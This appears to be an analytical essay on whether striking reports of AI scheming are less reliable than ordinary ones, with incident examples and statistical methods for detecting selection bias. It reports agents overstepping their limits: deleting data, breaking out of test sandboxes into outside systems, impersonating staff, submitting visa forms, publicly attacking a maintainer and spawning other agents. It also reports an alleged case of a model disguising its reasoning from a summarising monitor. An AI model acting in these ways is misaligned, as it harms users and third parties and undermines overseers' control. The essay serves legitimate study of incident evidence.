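The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts published between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation, and contained either a word that might suggest scheming or an expression of alarm. The alarm terms included "terrifying", "skynet" and a skull emoji. The scheming terms were broader and included "problem" and "mess", so the collection also contained many dull posts.

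A fast language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then removed posts clearly unrelated to scheming. That left 183,420 posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each of these, including the text in any screenshots, and scored it from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, the researchers' threshold for a credible report. Many described the same event, and merging them left 698 separate incidents.

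| Score | Incidents | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | Clear evidence, but it is partial or open to doubt, or the behaviour is minor |
| 6 | 152 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope |
| 7 | 29 | Strong, verifiable evidence of a multi-step departure from the user's wishes, or of notable concealment |
| 8 | 1 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert |
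| 9 | 0 | Unambiguous evidence of serious behaviour that is both strategic and covert |

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The model's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, the highest of nine models tested. This doesn't quite show that the model is a better judge than a person, because the consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores. Averaging cancels out some of each expert's quirks, so a competent third judge would tend to agree with the consensus more than the two experts agree with each other.

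The researchers also chose the 52 posts to include both good examples and irrelevant ones, which are easier to tell apart than posts that score 5 and 7. Agreement doesn't show that a report is true, because two experts and a model may all give the same high score to a skilful forgery.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More talk about scheming therefore can't account for most of the increase in incidents.

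But people were also handing more work to agents. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running them, came out in November 2025, and several companies released models better suited to agent work. If agents took on five times as many tasks and misbehaved at the same rate as before, the count would have risen by about as much as it did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the rise came from greater use, a growing tendency to scheme, or a change in what users report.

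The attention an incident received was a poor guide to its score. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about one incident, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. Six were about the incident with the highest score, in which an agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code.

### Why the scores cannot settle the question

Only 30 of the 698 incidents (4.3%) scored 7 or more. This does not confirm Sagan's remark that the most alarming reports are the hardest to support, because a single score covers both the credibility of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour, and the top levels require both. A trivial incident cannot score 9 even if it is perfectly documented, and neither can a report that an agent emptied its owner's bank account if the only evidence is a blurry screenshot.

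The score of 5 is the most ambiguous because it can go to either a serious or a minor incident with gaps in the evidence. Suppose, as the scale implies, that the 30 top incidents were serious and well supported, and the 152 that scored 6 were minor and well supported. If all 516 incidents that scored 5 were serious with flawed evidence, the phi coefficient between seriousness and good evidence would be −0.89, a very strong trade-off. If they were all minor instead, it would be +0.36, and the published scores are consistent with either case.

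The scoring also removed most of the reports that would show a trade-off. An ordinary error scores at most 1, even if the user posts a complete log, and a dramatic claim with no transcript or screenshot is supposed to score 0. So the 698 incidents include hardly any well-documented ordinary errors or undocumented dramatic claims.

A report can also be serious without being striking. Between late December and early March, six users reported that Claude had deleted their data, including an app's directory, a database and a Downloads folder. The sixth loss may have been as serious as the first, but it was much less surprising.

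Shaffer Shane and colleagues asked their model to rate each incident's novelty, which is closer to strikingness. The scale ran from a type of incident that safety researchers already discuss widely to one that challenges the field's key assumptions. They also asked for a separate rating of harm and for the type of evidence, such as a transcript or a link to the chat. A table of novelty against type of evidence would be the most direct test of the trade-off possible with existing data, but they don't report one.

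Such a table would have to cover all 183,420 screened posts. Using only the 895 that scored 5 or more could create a trade-off by itself, much as McElreath's reviewers do, because a post with weak evidence may need to be impressive in some other way to be included. Even the full table would be flawed, because the same model rated both novelty and evidence from the same post, and vivid writing might have raised both ratings.

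### Severe harm, uncertain motive

Some of the incidents did serious damage. A coding agent deleted a company's production infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. Another was asked to clear a cache and erased a user's whole drive, including years of photographs. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency's reserves gave away tokens worth about $270,000 to someone who had asked for a tiny fraction of that, and the token's price fell by 60%. At Amazon's cloud business, an agent decided to delete and rebuild an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The most serious case is a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot reinforced a man's paranoia before a murder-suicide.

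Shaffer Shane and colleagues found it difficult to attribute these more severe harms to strategic scheming. Misread instructions or a failure to foresee what a command would do could explain most of them at least as well. Even if the allegations in the lawsuit are true, it is not clear that the chatbot understood at all what it was doing wrong.

This resembles Sagan's trade-off, but it involves an incident's severity and the agent's motive. A 13-hour outage is easy to confirm because customers notice it, but it provides almost no evidence of why the agent acted, since an agent can wreck a database without having a hidden goal. So the worst incidents can be among the best documented and still provide some of the weakest evidence of scheming.

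One of the most novel behaviours in the study fits Sagan's remark better. A second model summarises Claude's written reasoning for the user. A screenshot appeared to show Claude deceiving that model by sending it disguised text, as if to hide what it was thinking. The researchers say they could not verify the transcript.

### Reports that failed or said too much

The best-known striking report to be discredited is older than any of these. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had to destroy missile sites. Hamilton said the drone earned points for each site, so when its human operator called off a strike, it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to control it.

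The story spread around the world within days. The Air Force then denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton explained that he had misspoken and that the drone scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military.

Hamilton was a named, senior expert speaking in public, so analysts who judge reports by their witnesses would have rated his story highly. But it lacked data that anyone else could check, and its plot was already familiar from films. Nobody had to lie for the story to spread. Hamilton described a hypothetical example as if it had happened, and journalists found it irresistible.

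Dull reports can also be unreliable. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence lawyer's brief cited two cases that did not exist. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted not having checked the brief properly and could not explain where the cases came from, but denied using generative AI to write that part of it. The court struck out the citations and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, but did not determine how the fictitious cases got into the brief.

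Axis Intelligence's LLM Production Incident Tracker nevertheless listed the case among its 48 documented incidents and named generative AI as the system involved, even though the entry reported the lawyer's denial. The tracker's rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. They also require the automated check to find an exact quotation in the source, but as Newsroom America points out, a document can contain the quoted words without supporting the label attached to them.

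The tracker may still be right about what happened. In April 2026, *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (News Channel Nebraska, 2026) reported that another lawyer had denied using AI, despite 57 errors in 63 citations. *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Lawyer Over AI Divorce Brief* (Jimenez, 2026) reported that the same court suspended the lawyer a week later, and that the lawyer had by then admitted using AI. A denial is therefore weak evidence that AI was not involved. But the judgment in *State v. Smith* doesn't show that AI was involved, and the tracker claims to list only cases where the source shows this.

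By the end of 2026, invented citations were among the most ordinary AI failures. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions involving material that AI had fabricated. Most such reports should be reliable, since each has a court document behind it, but the document may show only that the citation was false, without showing that AI produced it. A British list compiled by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October 2026, and Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, says that the total includes both suspected and confirmed cases. Anyone who copied the total without that note would lose the distinction.

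Other corrections in 2026 did not dispute that an event had happened but changed its meaning. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet during four cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the company's explanation that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude reached outside systems without having decided to break out, although the disclosure alone sounds like an escape.

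The explanation suits Anthropic, which would rather admit to a configuration mistake than to a model that wants to escape. But anyone with access to the instructions and network settings could easily test it, so publishing a false explanation would be risky. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) criticizes the year's headlines more broadly because he thinks "rogue" attributes a human motive to the software and obscures more important questions about what happened.

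### Striking reports with good evidence

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI reports that the agents unexpectedly began communicating with one another, got around the controls, and broke into both OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did much of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI describes the intrusion as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

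Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents, and days later OpenAI acknowledged causing it. The story would have sounded like a hoax if someone had posted it on X. It is believable mainly because the evidence comes from parties with different interests, and OpenAI had good reason to wish that someone else was responsible.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, then published an outside assessment of the episode. It describes roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation. Some of them came across an unauthorised "message board" and joined the attack. The two organisations' reports share the same text, so they count as a single outside check.

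OpenAI set the dates that the check covered, and the check left out both the earlier incidents during training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. These limits leave room for doubt about the wider story, but very little doubt that the agents broke into Hugging Face.

A stranger but less serious case involves visa applications. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a model Anthropic was testing submitted 20 of them through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents but did not name the affected systems.

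The applications did no damage. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had broken into its systems. Willison (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that all 20 were incomplete. The evidence is good because the department could look for the forms and Anthropic could search its own records. These checks are not fully independent, however, because the department heard about the applications from Anthropic. An unfinished visa form presumably looks much like any other, so without Anthropic's records people might never have known that a machine sent these.

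In October 2026 AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and impersonated members of its staff. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, there were three such events during a safety evaluation by Trajectory Labs, and the agents reached no private data. As the target, Epoch AI could examine what had happened on its own site. Because it named the evaluator, outsiders could also ask Trajectory Labs about the events.

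The agent that attacked a programmer had offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. This was the only incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored 8.

Much of the evidence was public from the start, because the agent submitted its code and published its attack openly, and Shambaugh wrote his own account. The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which did not explicitly ask for such an attack. Those instructions are weaker evidence than the blog post because they came from the person with the most to gain from blaming the agent. The post certainly appeared, and the agent probably came up with it unprompted.

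Sometimes outsiders can find such events without help from the company or the target. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used records from a Portuguese web archive and a public service for scanning web addresses. They found what appear to be AI agents aggressively probing government sites, including two crude, failed hacking attempts. They found no case in which the agents obtained non-public information. Other researchers can check the same records, which is a great advantage over a screenshot. But a record of a request to a website doesn't establish with certainty who or what sent it, so the researchers write that agents "appear" to be responsible.

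Wikis provide a similar record because they normally keep a history of every edit. Moody describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks, at one point posing as an administrator. After the takeover became public, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites. Willison quotes the foundation confirming that it had found edits by OpenAI agents there too.

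Sagan's argument about burglar alarms applies better to incidents in which an AI agent acts on another organisation's computers than to private conversations with a chatbot. When a chatbot says something bizarre, the user and the company have a record, but often neither publishes it. An agent's actions also leave traces on the other organisation's computers, and that organisation has its own reasons to report them. As agents do more work on the open internet, someone who had no part in the failures should therefore be able to check a larger share of the striking ones.

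Someone still has to search the logs to find an incident. Anthropic found the four tests with internet access by scanning about 481 million transcripts. One of them took place in January 2026, and nobody discovered it until August. The visa application from May came to light in late September. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the German wiki for many months before the public did. At any moment, then, the public record probably lacks several striking events that are already fully logged.

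Disclosures can also overstate a problem. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reviewed 122 runs of its own tests and found 19 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the test allowed. AISI explained that these were not 19 separate incidents, because most came from one long line of activity by a single agent. The cases occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. Incident records seldom show how often nothing went wrong, so this rate is unusually informative, but 10 runs of a test designed to draw out attacks are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

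### Sagan's three claims, applied to AI

Striking AI incidents have happened. Agents taking a test broke into another company, and a model applied for visas that nobody wanted. The boldest claim people draw from Sagan's remark, that there is nothing striking to find, is therefore false for AI.

A narrower version of the dilemma could still hold for one kind of event, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server without instructions during ordinary use. Some posts on X describe agents that created other agents without permission. In one, an agent called JARVIS set up a second agent, VISION, to help with its workload. This is some way short of an escape, and the evidence for it is a post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues detected no catastrophic incident. They also found no case of a model deliberately underperforming on a test or faking good behaviour during training, but they attribute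 this to having looked at ordinary use, where there is no test to underperform on.

How much such an absence proves depends on the search. If a company scans hundreds of millions of transcripts for a behaviour it knows how to recognise and finds nothing, the behaviour is probably rare in those transcripts. The lack of any news story proves much less, since no one reported the internet access in January until August 2026.

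The claim that no report is both reliable and striking is also false for AI. The Hugging Face breach refutes it, because the target, the company responsible and outside investigators all support the report, and only a very strict standard of reliability would exclude it. The matplotlib incident is a second counterexample if we count only the claim that the agent published the attack.

A defender of Sagan could also demand proof that an AI system pursued a hidden goal of its own. By that standard, there may still be no reports that are both striking and reliable. No incident in the X study scored 9, and OpenAI says its agents were trying to solve the tests they had been given. Such proof would have to establish why a system acted, which can be only partly determined from logs of its actions. The systems' written reasoning might help, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that it doesn't always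 reflect what drives their behaviour. So even if some systems do scheme, reports that prove it will be scarce.

After the summer of 2026, agents that attack websites were no longer very surprising, so a rater who judged the Hugging Face breach by today's expectations might call it reliable but unexotic. If raters always did this, no confirmed report could count as striking, and the claim that striking reports are unreliable could never be refuted.

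That leaves the trade-off itself, the claim that the more striking reports tend to be less reliable. It is easy to find an example for each of the four combinations:

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary event | Court decisions that establish an AI-invented citation | The tracker's claim that AI was involved in *State v. Smith* |
| Striking event | The Hugging Face breach | The screenshot of Claude disguising its reasoning |

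The trade-off depends on how many reports belong in each cell, and nobody has counted them. The examples here can't stand in for a count, because they are in the table precisely for fitting their cells. Measuring the trade-off would take a collection that includes ordinary and striking reports, strong and weak ones, with separate ratings of surprise and evidence for the same claim in each report. Every existing record falls short somewhere:

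| Record | Why it cannot measure the trade-off |
|---|---|
| The three incident databases | They have no rating of how surprising an event was |
| The posts on X | The published score combines evidence with seriousness, and ordinary errors get almost no points |
| Collections of court decisions on invented citations | They cover one kind of event, so strikingness hardly varies |
| Companies' own disclosures | They consist of incidents the company has already confirmed and chosen to reveal |

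Whether striking reports are less reliable may well depend on where they come from. Among users' posts, they probably are, because they attract hoaxes and jokes. Among incidents that reach outside organisations, the striking ones could be more reliable because they can receive more scrutiny. The Hugging Face breach received an outside investigation that used about $400,000 worth of computing, while nobody spends close to that much investigating a wrong refund. A collection that mixed the two kinds of report could show a trade-off, the reverse or no relationship, depending on how many of each it included.

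## How to detect the selection in a collection of reports

The first step in finding out whether a collection has a trade-off between strikingness and reliability, and whether selection created it, is to score every report for both. Hynek did this for UFO reports with his ratings of strangeness and probability. Different people should give the two scores, and neither group should see the other's. A rater who gives both may mark down a story's evidence because the story seems preposterous, which creates a trade-off in the scores, or mark it up because the story is vivid and enjoyable, which hides one.

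The strikingness raters need only a neutral sentence that gives the alleged event and its date, such as "In March 2025 an AI agent hired a lawyer". A list of the kinds of incident already on record by then would help them judge how striking the event was at the time. The reliability raters have to read the evidence, so they will learn what the report is about, but they can answer questions that don't depend on how plausible the event seems. These include whether there is a complete log, whether anyone other than the person reporting has examined it, and whether a user could have made the document in five minutes.

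The reliability score should measure the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the report is true, because a striking claim is less likely to be true than an ordinary one with equally good evidence.

Some reports can't be scored. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a study of more than 750 incidents, concludes that uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable, including about the cause and severity of harm. Raters therefore need a "cannot tell" option. The analyst should publish how many striking and how many ordinary reports were rated "cannot tell", because the result can depend on how the analyst treats those reports, as it did with the Air Force's "insufficient information" cases.

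### Intelligence reports and drug side effects

Intelligence agencies have long used two scales. British naval intelligence developed the best-known system, the Admiralty code, during the Second World War. It gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces NATO's version from 2003:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
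| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The number would make a poor reliability score for AI reports because it partly measures surprise. An unconfirmed report gets a 3 if it fits the target's known behaviour, a 4 if it conflicts with that behaviour, a 5 if the conflict is marked, and a 6 if there is no known behaviour to compare it with. Anyone who graded unconfirmed AI reports this way and compared the grades with strikingness would find a trade-off that came from the grading rules.

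The letter doesn't have this fault, but it describes the source's past record. Most people who post a screenshot of a misbehaving agent have no such record, so nearly all of them would get an F.

Under NATO's standard, officers should judge the two scales independently, but many don't. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an army field exercise in which 87% of the graded reports had matching grades, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2. Some matching is legitimate, since good sources tend to supply true information, but a grade given to three-quarters of reports has probably become a default. Samet then tested 37 army captains who had nearly finished an intelligence course, and only about a quarter treated the scales as independent. Instructions alone are evidently not enough, which is a good reason to have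 a different person rate each scale.

Drug regulators usually know that a patient fell ill, but not whether the drug was responsible. WHO-UMC, the World Health Organization's collaborating centre for drug monitoring in Uppsala, Sweden, sorts such reports into four grades: certain, probable, possible and unlikely. Two further categories cover reports that need more data and reports that nobody can assess because the information is missing or contradictory. A version for AI incidents should likewise separate reports awaiting a company's logs from reports whose logs no longer exist.

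The centre deliberately gives previous knowledge a smaller role, because it collects reports to discover unexpected reactions. Yet an unexpected reaction can still be excluded from the top grade, "certain", which requires the event to be a specific medical disorder or a recognised effect of drugs. An event that is neither cannot qualify, even if it stopped when the patient came off the drug and returned when the patient took it again. Under a similar rule for AI, the incident in which the agent sent a letter of condolence to a paper supplier could not get the top grade if nobody had a name for that kind of failure, however complete the logs were.

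### What a single score hides

Samet suggested replacing the two military scales with one number, the probability that a report is true. That would suit an officer deciding whether to act on a report, but it would discard the information needed to detect a trade-off. Suppose raters take four reports from each of two collections and score each report from 1 to 5 for strikingness and from 1 to 5 for evidence. They then add the two scores.

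| Report | Collection A: strikingness + evidence | Collection B: strikingness + evidence | Total in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 3 | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 + 5 | 3 + 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 + 1 | 3 + 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 + 3 | 4 + 4 | 8 |

The correlation between strikingness and evidence is −0.71 in collection A and +1 in collection B. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell the two collections apart.

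Schulze-Makuch and Reichhardt's scale for UFO sightings mixes how reliable a report is with how mysterious the sighting remains, although its name refers only to reliability. A long sighting recorded by several sensors scores VI. The score rises to VIII if experts review the sighting and can't explain it, rises to VII if they find a plausible explanation that others dispute, and drops to 0 if they explain it beyond reasonable doubt. The recordings are the same in all four cases, so the differences in score come from the mystery. The 0-to-9 score that Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave to posts about AI scheming likewise mixes the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour.

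### Comparing published reports with the rest

Once every report has one score for how striking it is and another for how strong its evidence is, the analyst can calculate the correlation between them in the published collection and again in a sample chosen without the same inclusion rule. The simplest choice is a random sample of all submissions, including those the editors rejected. If the trade-off appears only among the published reports, selection created it. If it is just as strong among the submissions, the striking reports probably had weaker evidence from the start, for example because hoaxers prefer striking stories.

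| Correlation among published reports | Correlation among all submissions | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Selection created the trade-off |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | Striking submissions already had weaker evidence |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | Both |
| −0.25 | −0.5 | Selection weakened an existing trade-off |

The last row can occur when editors choose mainly for strikingness.

The test doesn't need huge samples. With 200 reports from each group, a real difference between −0.5 and −0.25 would be statistically significant about four times in five. With 50 from each, it would usually miss that difference but would probably detect one between −0.5 and 0.

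Disagreement among raters can produce a false result. Random errors in the scores pull a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(rater agreement on strikingness × rater agreement on reliability)

Agreement here means the correlation between two raters who score the same reports. If it is 0.7 on both scales, a true correlation of −0.5 will appear as −0.35. Rejected submissions may be less detailed and harder to score. If agreement on them is only 0.4 on both scales, the same true correlation will appear as −0.2, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the trade-off has almost vanished. Some reports in each sample therefore need a second rater on each scale, so that the analyst can measure agreement and correct the observed correlations.

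#### Whose selection?

Comparing two samples detects only the selection that happens between them. The AI Incident Database has received about four submissions for every incident it lists, but many were presumably about incidents already listed, so the ratio doesn't show how many the editors rejected. More importantly, most submissions were news articles that contributors had chosen to send in. Comparing submissions with published entries would test for selection by the editors, but if the submissions themselves showed a trade-off between how striking and how reliable they were, selection by journalists or contributors could still have caused it.

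To detect selection by contributors, a researcher would need a random sample of news articles about AI failures, including those nobody submitted. Detecting selection by journalists would require a list of failures that doesn't depend on the news, such as a register to which companies must report.

A register also differs from a news database in its evidence. If companies have to supply logs, nearly every report will be well documented, and the trade-off may disappear for that reason alone. In a fairer test, raters would score every incident in the register using only the documents the company filed, and the analyst would compare the correlation in the whole register with the correlation among the incidents that also reached the news. Both groups would have the same kind of evidence, so any difference in the correlation would come from selection by the news.

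The US register of crashes involving automated driving could support such a test, although it covers only one kind of event. Broader registers are mostly closed to outsiders. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a few leading developers, and doesn't require public disclosure. New York's law, which applies from 2027, is similar. The authorities could still run the test themselves and publish only the correlations.

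Selection is easier to detect in the X posts about AI scheming, because the researchers also collected the posts they later screened out. It would help to compare the posts that scored 5 or more with all those that passed the first screening. But the first screening also favoured posts with more evidence. Under its instructions, a post that described a worrying behaviour with limited evidence went in a lower category than one with chat logs or screenshots, so the comparison should also include a random sample of the posts this screening removed.

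#### Did later checking cause it?

A trade-off can also appear after publication if people investigate some reports more than others. To detect this, raters can score each report's reliability twice, first using only the evidence available when it entered the collection, then adding the evidence that has emerged since. If the trade-off appears only in the second set of scores, neither the editors nor the original witnesses caused it. Investigators may have documented the ordinary incidents more thoroughly, or found that the evidence for many striking ones was weaker than it had looked.

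### Corrections and retractions

If nobody kept the rejected submissions, an analyst can look for indirect signs of selection, such as whether editors and journalists correct or withdraw striking reports more often than ordinary ones. An advantage of this check is that it counts errors somebody found instead of relying on a rater's opinion of the evidence.

A false report gets corrected only if somebody checks it. Suppose a database has 100 striking and 100 ordinary reports, and 20 of each are false. If people check half of the striking reports and a tenth of the ordinary ones, they will find about ten false striking reports and two false ordinary ones. The correction rates of 10% and 2% make striking reports look five times as likely to be false, though the two groups are equally reliable.

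Striking stories can also look more reliable than they are if nobody follows up on them. Newspapers seldom followed up when medical findings they had covered later failed. A low correction rate among striking AI stories might mean that journalists had lost interest.

Dividing the corrections by the number of reports checked would give the right answer in the example, 20% for both groups. This requires a record of the checks that found nothing wrong, which people seldom publish. It also assumes that people don't choose to check the reports they already doubt. The analyst should compare reports of the same age, because people have had more time to correct older ones. The analyst should also use archived copies of the database in case its editors deleted refuted entries.

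### Surges after publicity

Publicity about one incident can prompt people to report others like it. Drug-safety researchers call this *notoriety bias*. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* explains that attention can increase reports of a known side effect even if the side effect has not become more common. A similar surge in AI reports after a famous story would suggest that publicity influences what enters the collection.

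For example, in 2017 New Zealand's drug-funding agency switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of adverse reactions that followed. There were about six a month before any news coverage, 26 a month around the time of three newspaper stories, and 79 a month while a television channel was running four items. One of those items announced that more than 200 people had reported reactions.

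Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Reports of dizziness, which the items did not mention, also rose from 0.2 to 7 a month. The coverage may therefore have made patients more alert to side effects in general.

These reports may have been true, because expecting a side effect can make people feel it. Something roughly similar can happen with AI. Users who read about a chatbot that begged for its life may try to get their own to do the same, and some will succeed. Those conversations would be real, but many would not have happened without the story.

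The dates of the events can help separate publicity from a real increase. If a story about agents deleting files appears in March and people then report many deletions from January and February, the story must have changed what they reported, because it can't have changed how often agents deleted files before it came out. If reports made after the story also resemble the famous case but have weaker evidence than earlier reports, publicity is probably adding to the trade-off between how striking reports are and how reliable they are.

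But often there is no surge. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) compared reports on 100 drugs before and after the US Food and Drug Administration issued safety alerts. For 43 of the drugs, they could also choose a sham alert date, five quarters before the real one. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and rose by at least half after seven of each. Anyone who had looked only at the real dates would have mistaken ordinary fluctuations and growth for the effect of an alert.

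The sham dates are an imperfect comparison because they fall before the real alert, when rising reports may have prompted the agency to act. This might explain why, over four quarters, the median change in reports of the side effects named in the alerts was a 59% rise after the sham dates and a 5% fall after the real ones. Four of the five researchers worked for AdverseEvents, which had an interest in finding such reports trustworthy because its business was analysing them. Even so, the study shows that official warnings don't reliably cause surges in reports, and that judging whether a warning caused a surge requires a comparison date.

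A collection without surges can still be heavily selected, because journalists may consistently prefer striking stories. Surges are also hard to spot in AI reports because AI use is growing so fast. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful chatbot responses to US users seeking support over suicide or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But they also estimate that the total number of conversations in which users sought this support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with harmful responses fell from about 60% to 33%. Counting only the harmful responses would have made chatbots seem to be getting worse.

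News coverage changes too. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, that public attention brings more incidents into the AI Incident Database, while routine failures may get less coverage as people become used to them. They suspect the second effect is much larger. If so, the average entry could become more striking over time without a surge in publicity or any change in how AI systems fail.

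### Overlap between databases

Comparing two incomplete databases can help show how much both are missing. The method, called *capture–recapture*, comes from counting animals. A biologist marks some fish, puts them back and later nets a second batch. If a third of the second batch are marked, the biologist concludes that about a third of all the fish are marked.

Suppose one database lists 600 AI incidents, another lists 500, and 200 appear in both. The second database includes 200 of the first one's 600 incidents, or a third. If it includes a third of all incidents as well, its 500 entries are a third of the total, which must be 1,500. In general, with n₁ and n₂ incidents on the two lists and m on both:

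N = n₁n₂/m = 600 × 500/200 = 1,500

The databases have 900 different incidents between them, so both have missed an estimated 600.

The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails for AI databases. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on largely the same sources, so a famous incident is likely to be in both and an obscure one in neither.

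Suppose there are 3,300 incidents, 150 of them so famous that both databases include them. The other 3,150 are obscure. The first database finds one in seven of these, and the second independently finds one in nine.

| | Incidents | First database | Second database | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Obscure | 3,150 | 450 | 350 | 50 |
| Total | 3,300 | 600 | 500 | 200 |

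As before, one database has 600 incidents, the other has 500, and 200 appear in both, so the formula gives 1,500, less than half the true number. If the lists were independent, they would share only about 91 incidents. The shared news raises the overlap to 200, or 2.2 times as many, so the estimate is too low by the same factor. The usual margin of error, about 130 either way, doesn't include this error because it covers only chance.

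Incidents that can never reach the news, such as the nurse's faulty credit check, cause a further error. If both databases rely entirely on newspapers, the formula can at best estimate how many incidents newspapers covered.

Capture–recapture can also test for selection directly if the analyst applies it to striking and ordinary incidents separately. The same databases might divide like this:

| | First database | Second database | Both | Estimated total | Share in first database |
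|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking | 300 | 250 | 150 | 500 | 60% |
| Ordinary | 300 | 250 | 50 | 1,500 | 20% |

The estimated total rises from 1,500 to 2,000 because striking incidents no longer inflate the overlap used to estimate the rest. A striking incident also appears to be three times as likely as an ordinary one to enter the first database. But if the striking incidents in both databases come from the same few famous stories, the overlap among those incidents will still be too high. The formula will then underestimate the number of striking incidents and overestimate the share of them that the databases cover.

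Poor matching usually raises the estimate instead. If the analyst recognises only 150 of the 200 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 1,500 to 2,000. Matches are easy to miss because databases can record incidents differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared AIAAIC's 905 entries with the AI Incident Database's 657 as of May 2024 and found different data structures and slightly different scopes. Duplicates also inflate the estimate. If the second database's 500 entries describe only 400 incidents, and 200 of those also appear in the first, the estimate should be 1,200, not 1,500.

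Lists from different kinds of sources, such as news reports and court records, should give better estimates of the total number of incidents than two lists of news reports. The estimates can still be misleading if the lists cover different kinds of events. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that conventional databases underrepresent the scheming incidents they collected from X. A small overlap between those databases and the X collection would produce a very large estimated total. But some of the posts may describe behaviour that neither caused harm nor came close to it, and the AI Incident Database would exclude those even if its editors saw them. Before estimating the total, the analyst would have to remove every incident that could not have qualified for both lists.

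## How to correct estimates when only some reports are checked

Few people who collect AI incident reports have time to check them all. If they mostly check the striking ones, the share of checked reports that are confirmed can be very different from the share of all reports that are true. Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests, and their methods for correcting it need little more than arithmetic.

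A biopsy is the surest way to tell whether a patient has cancer, but it is unpleasant and expensive, so doctors mostly order one after a simpler test gives a worrying result. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues call this *partial verification*. Cronin and Vickers (2008) use an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* to show how badly partial verification can mislead.

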